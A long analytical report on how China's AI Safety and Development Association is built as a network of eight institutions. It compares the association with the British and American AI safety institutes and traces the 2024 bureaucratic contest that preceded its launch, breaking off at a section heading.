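# The network design of China's AI Safety and Development Association

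## The China AI Safety and Development Association and its launch in 2025

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a coalition of eight Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks that work on artificial intelligence. It launched in February 2025, alongside an international AI summit in Paris. Its members present it as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had begun to set up fifteen months earlier. Unlike the British and American institutes, which are government bodies with their own staff, CnAISDA is a network whose members keep their own staff, budgets and superiors. They share a name, a website and a claim to represent China in talks with the institutes abroad.

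Little about the association's inner workings is public. The fullest account is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and on hundreds of Chinese media reports and Communist Party documents. Most other information comes from the association's members, especially Tsinghua University in Beijing, and from a few outside observers.

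### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies, tests for or helps to reduce risks from advanced AI, whatever its official name. According to Singer and colleagues, some institutes deal mainly with existing harms, such as privacy violations, biased systems and AI-generated images of child abuse. Others concentrate on catastrophic risks, such as an AI-enabled attack on critical infrastructure or a system that humans can no longer control. Discussion of catastrophic risk usually centres on "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

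The first two institutes date from the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain's grew out of a Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months building a team inside government. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised that the new body would test frontier models before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the complete loss of human control. Sandle and Holton reported for Reuters that Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced the American institute in a speech at the same summit. In *At the Direction of President Biden …* (2023), the U.S. Department of Commerce placed it under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. Its main job was to evaluate the most advanced models, but it would also help develop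 standards for testing them and give outside researchers places to run their own tests.

A vice minister of science and technology led China's delegation to the Bletchley summit, where China signed a declaration resolving to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety. China was not among the governments that agreed to link their institutes at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. It was also not an initial member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch …* listed ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

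In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations and set out four areas of joint work: research, testing, shared ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The members had by then finished their first joint test, on a model from the American company Meta. Some Chinese experts attended parts of the San Francisco meeting as individuals, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. But China was not a member of the network and had no national institute that could have joined.

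The network has kept the same members since, but it and the British and American institutes have dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's institute (AISI) is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul, lists the same ten members, without China.

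### The eight members

Outsiders first learned who belonged to CnAISDA from its website, which DigiChina examined on 6 February 2025, five days before the launch. The site was in English only, many of its links were broken, and it listed eight "institutes". Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that convenes discussions on AI safety, sorted them in *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) into universities and research institutes, state-backed laboratories, and government-affiliated think tanks.

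Universities and research institutes:

- Tsinghua University, in Beijing, is China's leading university for science and engineering and supplies CnAISDA's address and telephone number.
- Peking University, also in Beijing, is the other university in the coalition and one of the most prestigious in the country.
- The Institute of Automation belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy, and works on brain-inspired AI among other subjects.

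State-backed laboratories:

- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a hub for technical AI work in the capital. The US government put it on a trade blacklist, the Entity List, in March 2025.
- The Shanghai AI Laboratory does technical research and evaluates models for safety.
- The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute is a smaller research institute under the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and it helped to organise the Paris launch.

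Government-affiliated think tanks:

- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) sits under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It works closely with the industry alliance through which 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.
- The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) sits under the same ministry. It does research for the government and coordinates more than twenty industry bodies, including the national semiconductor association.

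CCID has little connection to AI in particular and had played only a small part in international AI policy. Singer and colleagues call it the most surprising participant and offer two guesses about why it is included, neither supported by a document. CCID may provide coordination and support, as it does for industry associations, or it may represent industrial development among members who mostly care about safety.

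No AI company is a member, although MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025) described the association as a network of research entities from industry as well as academia. No ministry is a member either, and neither is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a municipal body whose name suggests it would be an obvious candidate. The list of members may be incomplete, since Tsinghua's account of the launch has "etc." after the eight names. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, says the founders "include" the same eight, without naming a ninth.

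Several members already tested AI models before they joined. CnAISDA had no visible staff or budget of its own in its first year.

Tsinghua matters more than the other seven. It provides the association's address, telephone number and many of the people on its website, and Singer and colleagues call it the "intellectual and organizational nucleus" of the association. They explain this partly by the place of universities in Chinese politics. Academics often bring policy ideas to the leadership and advise senior officials, and university presidents are generally party officials, so research priorities stay close to national ones. Tsinghua also has long experience of working with foreigners. American educational influence shaped its founding, and it maintains extensive partnerships abroad.

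### The people

CnAISDA had no announced director when it launched. Its website listed ten "experts" without describing their roles in the association.

The best known is Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Yao is dean of Tsinghua's College of AI and runs its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences. He is also one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings about extreme risks. BAAI is also closely involved in the dialogues, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS. Yao gave an equally stark warning at a 2024 conference in Shanghai, where he compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and said, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be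 eliminated."

Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy, is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the expert committee under the science ministry that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including the demand that AI always remain under human control. Zeng Yi is a professor at the Institute of Automation and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a municipal body that is not a member of the association. He has briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI and signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

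Fu Ying's position is less clear. A former vice minister of foreign affairs, she leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. She did more than anyone to explain CnAISDA to foreigners in its first days, on a panel in Paris and in an article for the *South China Morning Post*. Singer and colleagues did not find her on the association's website in June 2025. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later AI Frontiers article based on the same research, they call her its primary public spokesperson, which describes what she did, but they do not cite an appointment.

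The same article names other people from the website: Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory; Wei Kai of CAICT; and Xu Wei, Yao's deputy at the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences. Singer and colleagues call the leading figures "policy entrepreneurs", a political science term for people who put their effort and standing into getting a new policy or institution adopted.

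### The launch in Paris

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as Xi Jinping's special representative. He far outranked the vice minister who had gone to Bletchley. But the government delegation kept a low profile and left the announcement of CnAISDA to the academics.

Fu Ying spoke first, at a Tony Blair Institute forum on 10 February. Asked why China had no AI safety institute, she replied that it had set up a network "with government support", equivalent to other countries' institutes, according to *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. She said that many Chinese departments, institutions and companies were already working on AI safety, and that a network would let all of them take part.

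The launch itself followed on 11 February, as an official side event of the summit. *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, gives the organisers' own figures of more than 60 experts, over 150 on-site registrations and more than 140,000 online viewers. Xue Lan chaired the event and presented the association as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, the statement of principles China had issued in October 2023. He said the association would represent the Chinese side in dialogue with safety institutes around the world.

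The speakers gave development at least as much time as safety. Yao praised the Chinese company DeepSeek for building large models cheaply, then spoke about the need for cooperation on risk. Hu Guodong, who directs a laboratory of the industry ministry, talked about AI in farming, commerce and health care. Two foreign guests argued more strongly for safety. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, wanted powerful AI systems to pass strict safety evaluations before deployment, as new drugs must. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of the Canadian think tank CIGI, argued that countries can handle deepfakes and misinformation largely on their own, but that the risk of losing control over frontier AI requires coordination among the few countries that have the technology.

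At the event CnAISDA circulated a document in English and Chinese, the Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development. It has six points:

1. Build a global framework for AI safety, with the United Nations as the central platform for consultation and the safety institutes active in dialogue on common risks and best practice. The international community should keep abreast of the most advanced systems and be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models.
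2. Cooperate against misuse, including disinformation, the manipulation of public opinion, and the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals.
3. Cooperate against the gravest risks. Scientists and governments should reach a scientific consensus on risks and "red lines" (limits that no AI system should cross), set early warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and invest more in safety research.
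4. Make cooperation transparent and accountable, with research institutions, companies and governments sharing information on standards, regulation and technical work.
5. Strengthen technical safeguards through international research networks, joint scientific plans and expert panels that identify and assess global AI risks.
6. Help countries with less AI capacity to govern the technology, by means of infrastructure, platforms for safety testing, and exchanges on policy.

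The third point is the most striking, because France and India had announced their own safety bodies a month earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control. An early warning threshold is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which developers or governments must take notice. The initiative calls for such thresholds but does not propose any. The Chinese text does not use the word "threshold" and says only that the signatories want to "give early warning" (预警) of systems that could bring catastrophic or existential risk. The proposal could therefore seem more definite to foreign readers than to Chinese ones. It is unclear how much this difference matters, since the English version may just be a loose translation.

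Nearly all of the proposals are addressed to governments and the international community. The document includes no deadlines, funding or tests for CnAISDA to run. Its first point departs from China's usual diplomacy, because China has traditionally preferred to deal with such questions at the United Nations, and here a government-backed body gave the safety institutes a role alongside the UN.

### The names

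The body's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The usual English name replaces "network" with "association", omits "research", and puts safety before development.

Singer and colleagues suspect that the word order suits two audiences, with safety first for foreigners and development first at home. They also suggest that "association" may have been meant to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Both readings are inferences, and the founders' usage in the first week was too inconsistent to confirm either. Tsinghua's institute, in its English report on the launch, wrote "Development and Safety" in the headline and "Safety and Development" further down. Fu Ying's English remarks have "Chinese AI Safety and Development Network", while the Chinese version, *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), uses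 the standard Chinese name. The Chinese name has stayed constant and reflects the structure more accurately. Chinese official language commonly pairs development with safety, and DigiChina points out that balancing development and security is one of Xi Jinping's core themes.

The word for "safety" in the name, *anquan* (安全), also means "security" and is the second half of the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity. The intended sense is clear at an AI safety summit, but inside China a text on AI *anquan* may concern runaway models, hacked servers, politically sensitive output, or all three. CAICT published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, before the international field of AI safety had taken its present shape. The English version of the Paris initiative uses "AI safety" nearly throughout but "AI security research networks" in the fifth point, while the Chinese version uses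 *anquan* for both.

### The Chinese agencies that deal with AI

CnAISDA makes no rules, but several party and state agencies with overlapping roles do. The clearest guide to them is Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the American and Chinese presidents met in May 2026. He warns that parts of it are informed speculation, because turf wars inside the Chinese bureaucracy are hard to see from outside.

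The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) leads the writing and enforcement of binding rules on AI, and it already requires companies to register many models and have them tested before release. For most of its history it has looked mainly for political content, but in the past two years it has also begun to consider cyberattacks, psychological harm and loss of control. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, works under the CAC and writes much of the technical detail. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across the ministries. The leadership gave it this role after ChatGPT appeared but never formally announced it. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses and supplies technical support for regulation, much of it through bodies such as CAICT. The Ministry of Science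 and Technology advises the leadership on research direction and funds large projects. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs conducts AI diplomacy, which its arms control department coordinates.

None of them has assessing frontier AI risks as its main job. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities …* (2026) also concludes that China still has no clearly empowered evaluator of such risks. Sheehan writes that CnAISDA is not formally part of the government, but that he and others "were told" it comes under the NDRC.

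## What separates a network from a standalone safety institute

A network differs from a standalone safety institute mainly in whether it can do the work itself. A standalone institute has its own staff, budget, head and mandate, so if its director decides to test a model, its employees carry out the test, whereas a network has to ask one of its members to do it. This matters more than official status or name. CnAISDA's official status is a poor guide to what kind of body it is, because it seems to stand outside the government yet answer to a planning agency. Names are not much help either, because safety bodies are variously called institutes, centres, offices, associations and networks.

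A network and a standalone institute cannot be told apart by the work they do. Before CnAISDA existed, IAPS looked for Chinese organisations that did the same kinds of work as the British and American institutes: technical research, standards and international cooperation. Its five most promising candidates were CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the standards committee TC260, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and BAAI. All but TC260 now belong to CnAISDA, directly or through Tsinghua. Chinese organisations were therefore already performing most of the functions of a safety institute before China had a body that claimed to be one.

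ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, which predates CnAISDA, points out that the EU AI Office had regulatory functions and almost no focus on research. The office still served as the EU's safety institute because it represented the EU.

### Seven criteria

Outsiders can check seven things, at least in principle:

1. Legal existence: a law, a registration or a government's own organisation chart names the body as a distinct unit.
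2. Its own head: someone holds an office in the body itself, and not only in one of its members.
3. Its own staff: people work for the body full time and take instructions from its head.
4. Its own budget: the body has a known sum of money and decides how to spend it.
5. A written mandate: someone with authority over the body has published what it is supposed to do.
6. Power to direct: the head can give tasks to every part of the organisation, and can stop work as well as start it.
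7. Agreements with developers: AI companies have agreed with the body itself, and not just with one of its members, to let it examine their models.

All seven criteria can be met to different degrees. A head may be full-time, part-time or acting, and staff may be permanent or on loan. Even Britain's institute, the usual model of a standalone body, does not meet every criterion in its strictest form.

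### Britain and the United States

Britain's institute began with a budget of £50 million a year, according to Singer and colleagues. The AI Security Institute (AISI), as it is now called, says it has £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. It hires in its own name, and in August 2026 it was recruiting a programme manager. The advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), described the institute as the largest and best-funded team of its kind in the world.

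AISI also has a director whom outsiders can write to, while CnAISDA has no known director. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, served as AISI's interim director, and by September 2026 Henry de Zoete was director. That month the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete to complain that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

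Ministers have restated AISI's mandate several times. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025), then science secretary, stressed national security and protection from crime. A few months later, a member of parliament asked how AISI's remit differed from that of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. In *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, Clark (2025), a junior minister, replied that AISI's role was to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It does this by researching the risks and their possible impacts, and by developing ways to reduce them.

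AISI does less well on legal existence and on budget. It is part of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and its money comes through that ministry. In its latest annual report, DSIT (2026) lists the Government Office for Science and the Regulatory Horizons Council as functionally independent parts of the department, but not AISI. The ministry above AISI may have changed since then. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a September letter to the AI minister, went to the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Some of AISI's computing power is also shared, since it has priority access to national research computers.

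Britain's AISI counts as a standalone institute even though it has neither legal independence nor its own source of funding. It does have a chain of command, so its director can assign a team to study a particular risk.

The American body, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is lower in its government, as a unit of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. The department gave it a written mandate in the founding announcement, and it kept many of its core functions under the new name. Asia Society says it has the most expertise in testing frontier models within the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their models. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot license models or block their release.

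CAISI's leadership has been less stable than its work. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The Commerce Department then turned to Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science. The episode shows that CAISI has a leadership post and that senior officials care who holds it, though it is not a sign of independence.

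Asia Society gives no figure for CAISI's staff or budget. It reports only an argument that CAISI needs substantially more money because it must now evaluate systems that cost billions of dollars to train.

### CnAISDA's own resources

Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA in June 2025. In an October update for AI Frontiers, the same three researchers wrote that the association still lacked dedicated staff, a budget and a Chinese-language website. The update does not independently confirm their earlier findings.

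The association appears to have changed little by 2026. In the middle of that year, Asia Society still described it as a network of existing institutions that does not test models itself. The clearest example of its work is a closed-door workshop on frontier AI safety it organised in Shanghai on 18 July, during the World AI Conference. More than 70 people attended, including science officials from foreign embassies. Four other bodies co-hosted the workshop, three of them parts of Tsinghua.

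Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance published an account of the evening workshop that calls CnAISDA a "collaborative network" and identifies everyone by a position at another institution, and no one as a CnAISDA officer or employee. Andrew Yao opened the workshop as a dean and institute director at Tsinghua, and presented what "the Tsinghua team" had achieved in safety benchmarks and automated evaluation. Xue Lan and Xu Wei spoke as Tsinghua professors, and Xu Jia as a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

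The evidence that CnAISDA has no staff is stronger than the evidence that it has no budget. Staff usually leave traces, such as job advertisements, titles and bylines, and the published descriptions of CnAISDA mention none. This is not proof, since an organisation with thirty employees could publish similar descriptions. A budget is easier to overlook, because Tsinghua or the NDRC could pay for the website and the workshop from its own accounts without outsiders noticing.

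The website was still online in the spring of 2026. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes a sentence in English from the site's "About Us" page as it stood on 1 April. That does not settle whether the site has gained a Chinese version. (The memo also dates CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, four months too late.)

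CnAISDA's legal form is unknown. Its link to the NDRC rests mostly on hearsay, although according to AI Frontiers, an NDRC official has publicly confirmed that the government backs it. Government backing alone does not make CnAISDA an organisation, since governments also back conferences and research projects.

CnAISDA has described its tasks, but no ministry is known to have mandated them. According to the account of the July workshop, it will continue to advance research on evaluating frontier AI, promote safety standards and facilitate international dialogue. These are almost exactly the three functions IAPS had identified in the British and American institutes. So CnAISDA now claims to do the full job of a safety institute, whereas in its first months it presented itself mainly as speaking for China abroad.

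There is no sign that the association can direct its members. Sheehan finds it unclear whether it has any power beyond that of its member institutions. CAICT and CCID belong to the industry ministry, and a Tsinghua professor speaking for the association would have no obvious way to give them orders.

CnAISDA's closest thing to an agreement with developers is a set of safety commitments presented at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Chinese companies had first signed the commitments through CAICT's industry alliance, and a slightly expanded version appeared at the conference under CnAISDA's name. DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, was missing from the second. The commitments were public promises by companies about their own conduct and did not give CnAISDA a right to examine anyone's model.

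### Canada, France and India

Singer and colleagues group CnAISDA with the institutes of Canada, France and India, which they describe as also spreading the work across several existing organisations. AI Frontiers makes the same comparison with Canada and with INESIA, France's institute for AI evaluation and security. Both compare where the work takes place, which leaves open whether each institute has a central office with a head, staff and funding.

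The difference matters most for Canada. If a government office in Ottawa held the institute's money, chose the projects and paid outside researchers to carry them out, Canada would have a standalone institute with little in-house capacity, and the researchers would be its contractors. It would have a network much like CnAISDA if the participating organisations each brought their own money and agreed on a programme among themselves. The list of participants would look the same in both cases, so a reader would need the founding decision and the accounts to tell them apart.

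France and India raise a similar problem. A government office might coordinate several agencies and have some power to direct the work, but employ no technical staff to test models. It would not fit well as either a network or a standalone institute. France and India differ more clearly from China in that they did not leave the announcement to academics.

The table applies the criteria to all six bodies. "Open" means that the comparison with CnAISDA does not settle the point.

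| Criterion | Britain: AISI | United States: CAISI | China: CnAISDA | Canada, France and India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Part of a ministry, without functional independence | Unit of NIST, within the Commerce Department | Legal form unknown; reportedly outside the formal government | Open |
| Own head | Henry de Zoete (September 2026) | Chris Fall (from spring 2026) | None announced | Open |
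| Own staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus other teams | Yes, number not established | None found | Open |
| Own budget | £66 million a year, through its ministry | Public money, amount not established | None found | Open |
| Written mandate | Yes, from ministers | Yes, from the Commerce Department | Its own description of its tasks | France and India announced theirs; details open |
| Power to direct | Yes, over its own teams | Yes, over its own teams | None known over members | Open |
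| Agreements with developers | Yes | Yes, voluntary, with five companies | None known that give access to models | Open |

### Hard cases

Standalone institutes rely on outsiders too. AISI has more than £15 million to give in grants to external researchers, and it works with many other teams. An institute could even gather hundreds of universities and companies into a consortium that helps write its tests, and still be a standalone institute with a network around it. One way to tell the difference is to imagine that the outsiders leave. AISI would lose some research but still have a hundred people who can test models. If CnAISDA's eight members left, it would lose even its telephone number, which belongs to Tsinghua.

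CAISI is not the only part of the United States government that tests models. The Energy Department and its nuclear security agency have checked Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Asia Society describes them as the only parts of the government that run classified evaluations of frontier models as an ongoing practice. American testing is spread over several agencies, as Chinese testing is over several institutions, but the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories do not belong to CAISI or act in its name, and CAISI can do its own tests without them.

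Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe something like this wider pattern in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* when they write that Beijing is building a "distributed network". Their network includes standards bodies, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the AI companies, few of which belong to CnAISDA. In this sense, a network is a whole field of organisations with overlapping interests. CnAISDA is narrower and more definite, with a name, a list of members and a claim to speak for China.

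The Beijing institute is harder to classify. It has its own director, Zeng Yi, and its own identity, like a standalone institute, but according to Beijing Normal University it has also invited core research teams from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University, CAICT, Tsinghua and Beijing Normal University itself to work with it. The first four make up half of CnAISDA's membership, counting the academy's Institute of Automation, so two bodies with different designs draw on many of the same organisations.

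Whether the Beijing institute is a standalone institute or a network depends on who directs those teams. If Zeng can assign them work for months at a time, the institute has staff, whoever pays their salaries. If their home institutions decide when they join and leave, it is closer to a network with a director. Its separate identity and its director make it more plausible that the institute is standalone, but an invitation to collaborate is weak evidence for that.

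The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member of the network, may be closer to a standalone institute than the network itself. It has a director, Zhou Bowen, its own researchers and a widely used platform for evaluating models. Graylin and colleagues see it becoming China's closest equivalent to an engineering-focused evaluation laboratory, but they note little public evidence that it has legal authority to demand models from Alibaba, DeepSeek or other companies before release.

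CAISI has no such authority either and relies on agreements that companies can refuse, so that last point counts less against the laboratory than it seems to. But the laboratory clearly lacks a national mandate to evaluate other companies' models. It also builds frontier models, which makes it an awkward judge of its competitors. Still, if the Chinese government wanted an institute quickly, giving this laboratory a mandate would take less work than building up CnAISDA.

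### Adding a director, a budget and thirty staff

Suppose that the government chose to build up CnAISDA all the same, and could add only one thing.

Adding only a director would change the least. Foreign institutes would know whom to write to, and statements in the association's name would carry more weight. But CnAISDA would still be a network, because the director would have nobody to instruct and would probably already be busy running one of its members.

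With a budget but no director or staff, CnAISDA would at best become a funding body. It could pay the Shanghai AI Laboratory to test a particular model by a particular date and insist that it publish the method, which would give CnAISDA some influence over members it cannot command. But the members would still do all the work, and they would have to decide among themselves how to spend the money. The eight members might well each take a share.

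Thirty staff would make the association an institute if they could test models or do safety research and took their instructions from the association. Singer and colleagues suggest that the leading figures at Tsinghua might form part of a secretariat if the association ever creates one, but thirty people who arrange meetings and translate documents would only make the network run better. Members could lend and even pay the institute's staff, provided that no member could recall its people halfway through a test it disliked.

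Whether a body is a network or a standalone institute depends less on who funds it than on who decides what its staff do each day. AISI, which grew out of a taskforce that already had a team, is an institute even though a ministry funds it and it has no legal independence from that ministry.

Thirty staff is a small number, less than a third of AISI's technical staff. At AISI's ratio of spending to technical staff, they would cost a little under £20 million a year. This figure is only a rough guide, because the ratio also covers policy teams and other expenses, and costs in China are different.

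A team of this size could not replace the members, but it could start testing without waiting for agreements with developers. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the team could test those as soon as they came out. It would need the companies' consent only for unreleased or closed models. It could also test the Shanghai AI Laboratory's models, which would let CnAISDA assess a member's work without asking that member or any other.

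## Why China chose a coalition

Before CnAISDA existed, China already had two bodies that the central government could have made into a standalone national institute. The cities of Shanghai and Beijing each set one up in 2024 to work on AI safety and governance. The Beijing body had a director and a deputy director, and had received a visit from Britain's AI safety institute, before the central government announced anything. The central government instead backed a coalition that included neither body, and no official explanation for that decision is known.

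### The contest of 2024

After Britain and the United States founded their AI safety institutes in November 2023, some of China's leading AI scientists and policy scholars began to want one too. Singer and colleagues date the first public sign of this to June 2024, when Chinese and Western speakers discussed AI safety on a panel at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). After comments from Max Tegmark, the physicist who later spoke at CnAISDA's launch, several of the Chinese panellists were enthusiastic about a Chinese institute.

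Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in the same month. Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the full version of the IAPS survey, doubted that it was much of a hub, since it had no close connection to the government and its website was only in English. (CnAISDA's website would later be only in English too.)

In July the calls became more direct. According to ChinaTalk, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu who runs an AI institute at Tsinghua, argued at a conference that China should set up its own institute and join the growing international network. On 8 July several Shanghai government bureaus established the Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* describes it as a partnership between a Shanghai AI Laboratory research centre and a local centre that tests and certifies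 information security. A week later the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, which some observers took as a sign that frontier risks might become a priority.

Beijing then set up the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI". Zeng became its director. His deputy was Wei Kai, who heads the AI research institute of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. The city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises Beijing-AISI, according to Beijing Normal University. In October, Beijing-AISI hosted a meeting with Britain's AISI.

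Beijing-AISI was almost certainly established in September 2024. DigiChina puts its launch in that month, and Concordia AI reports that the city's bureaus established it on 3 September. Zeng signed *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (2024), an article dated 19 September, as director of Beijing-AISI. ChinaTalk describes Zeng as leading it "as of mid-2024", but that phrase comes from an aside about possible leaders in an article published that November, and may refer to preparations or just be imprecise.

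CnAISDA's eventual name was already in circulation by then. In a speech at the United Nations in September, Zeng showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name, and presented it as roughly analogous to a safety institute. DigiChina also found a website with the same Chinese name that the Internet Archive had first captured in September 2024. The site named no person or organisation behind it and was not the one CnAISDA used in February 2025. Other websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute appeared in the same period. When ChinaTalk asked in November where China's institute was, a reader replied that it already existed and posted a link. Yet in late October and early November, Chinese and foreign experts in Beijing were still saying that China had not announced its counterpart.

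Zeng's slide can be read in two ways. Officials may have settled on a network by September, in which case Zeng mentioned it early and officials spent the remaining months deciding who would own it and who would join. Or the network may have been Zeng's own proposal, like the one he announced in June, and the coalition later took over the name. In that case the slide is not evidence of when officials chose the design.

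Sheehan's account fits the second reading slightly better. According to a footnote in his 2026 guide to the Chinese AI bureaucracy, China did not want to be excluded from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose first meeting the Biden administration was preparing to host in November 2024. Foreign contacts in AI policy told China that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Chinese experts who cared about safety then began pressing the government to create one. The bureaucracy debated this through the late summer and autumn, and Sheehan heard that parts of it competed to own the new body. He writes that the bureaucracy eventually opted for an association of existing organisations.

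He does not name his informants, the foreign contacts or the competing agencies. The agencies he describes wanted to own the institute. Their contest was separate from the one between Beijing and Shanghai, in which cities and laboratories wanted to become the institute. ChinaTalk guessed in November that both contests were under way at once, with manoeuvring inside the party-state over the institute's location, staff and goals.

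The network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November, without a Chinese institute. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, reported that China still had no national institute and that there had been no news of activity at the Shanghai laboratory since its founding. CnAISDA's list of eight members, which appeared in February, included neither city's new body.

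### Avoiding a choice

According to Singer and colleagues, the network design spared the government from having to "pick winners" among Chinese institutions. Spelled out as an argument, the explanation goes like this:

1. China needed a counterpart to the foreign institutes, and needed it quickly.
2. Several institutions had strong claims to be that counterpart.
3. Choosing one of them would have cost the others something they would fight to keep.
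4. A coalition made it possible to have a counterpart without choosing.

China therefore created a coalition. Singer and colleagues do not set out this argument step by step. They present avoiding the choice as a consequence of the design, which does not show that it was the reason for it. A government might choose a network because it is cheap and discover only afterwards that nobody objected.

#### The need for a counterpart

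There is good evidence that exclusion worried people close to CnAISDA's founders. Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, a researcher previewed it in *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024), from CISS, the security centre that Fu Ying leads at Tsinghua. The researcher expected the meeting to improve the coordination of safety policy, but also to deepen the division of AI governance into blocs. The researcher thought Western countries might build a fairly exclusive technical network with an inner and an outer circle. Countries outside it would face technical barriers, and might have to choose between following its rules and going their own way. One of the preview's reviewers was Xiao Qian, vice dean of the Tsinghua institute that later co-hosted CnAISDA's launch.

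The preview does not call for a Chinese institute, however. Its author writes of "non-Western countries" without discussing China's own absence, and he complains that such summits encourage governments to compete in symbolic declarations that they never carry out.

Having an institute was also not a condition for every country. Kenya and Australia had none in November 2024, as ChinaTalk pointed out, but both received invitations. Kenya had not even signed the Seoul statement that started the network. The foreign contacts may have been mistaken, or the hosts may have applied a stricter condition to China than to friendlier countries. The argument largely holds in either case, because Chinese officials had a reason to create an institute if they believed that China could not be invited without one.

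The claim that China needed CnAISDA quickly is weaker. CnAISDA launched almost three months after the San Francisco meeting that had supposedly made it urgent. Promoting Beijing-AISI would surely have been faster than assembling eight institutions, since it already had a head and had met the British. Haste can therefore explain the coalition only if something else ruled out promoting Beijing-AISI. The Paris summit in February is a more plausible deadline than the San Francisco meeting. By then ten jurisdictions had launched institutes, and CnAISDA's website was online only days before the summit opened.

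#### The rival claims

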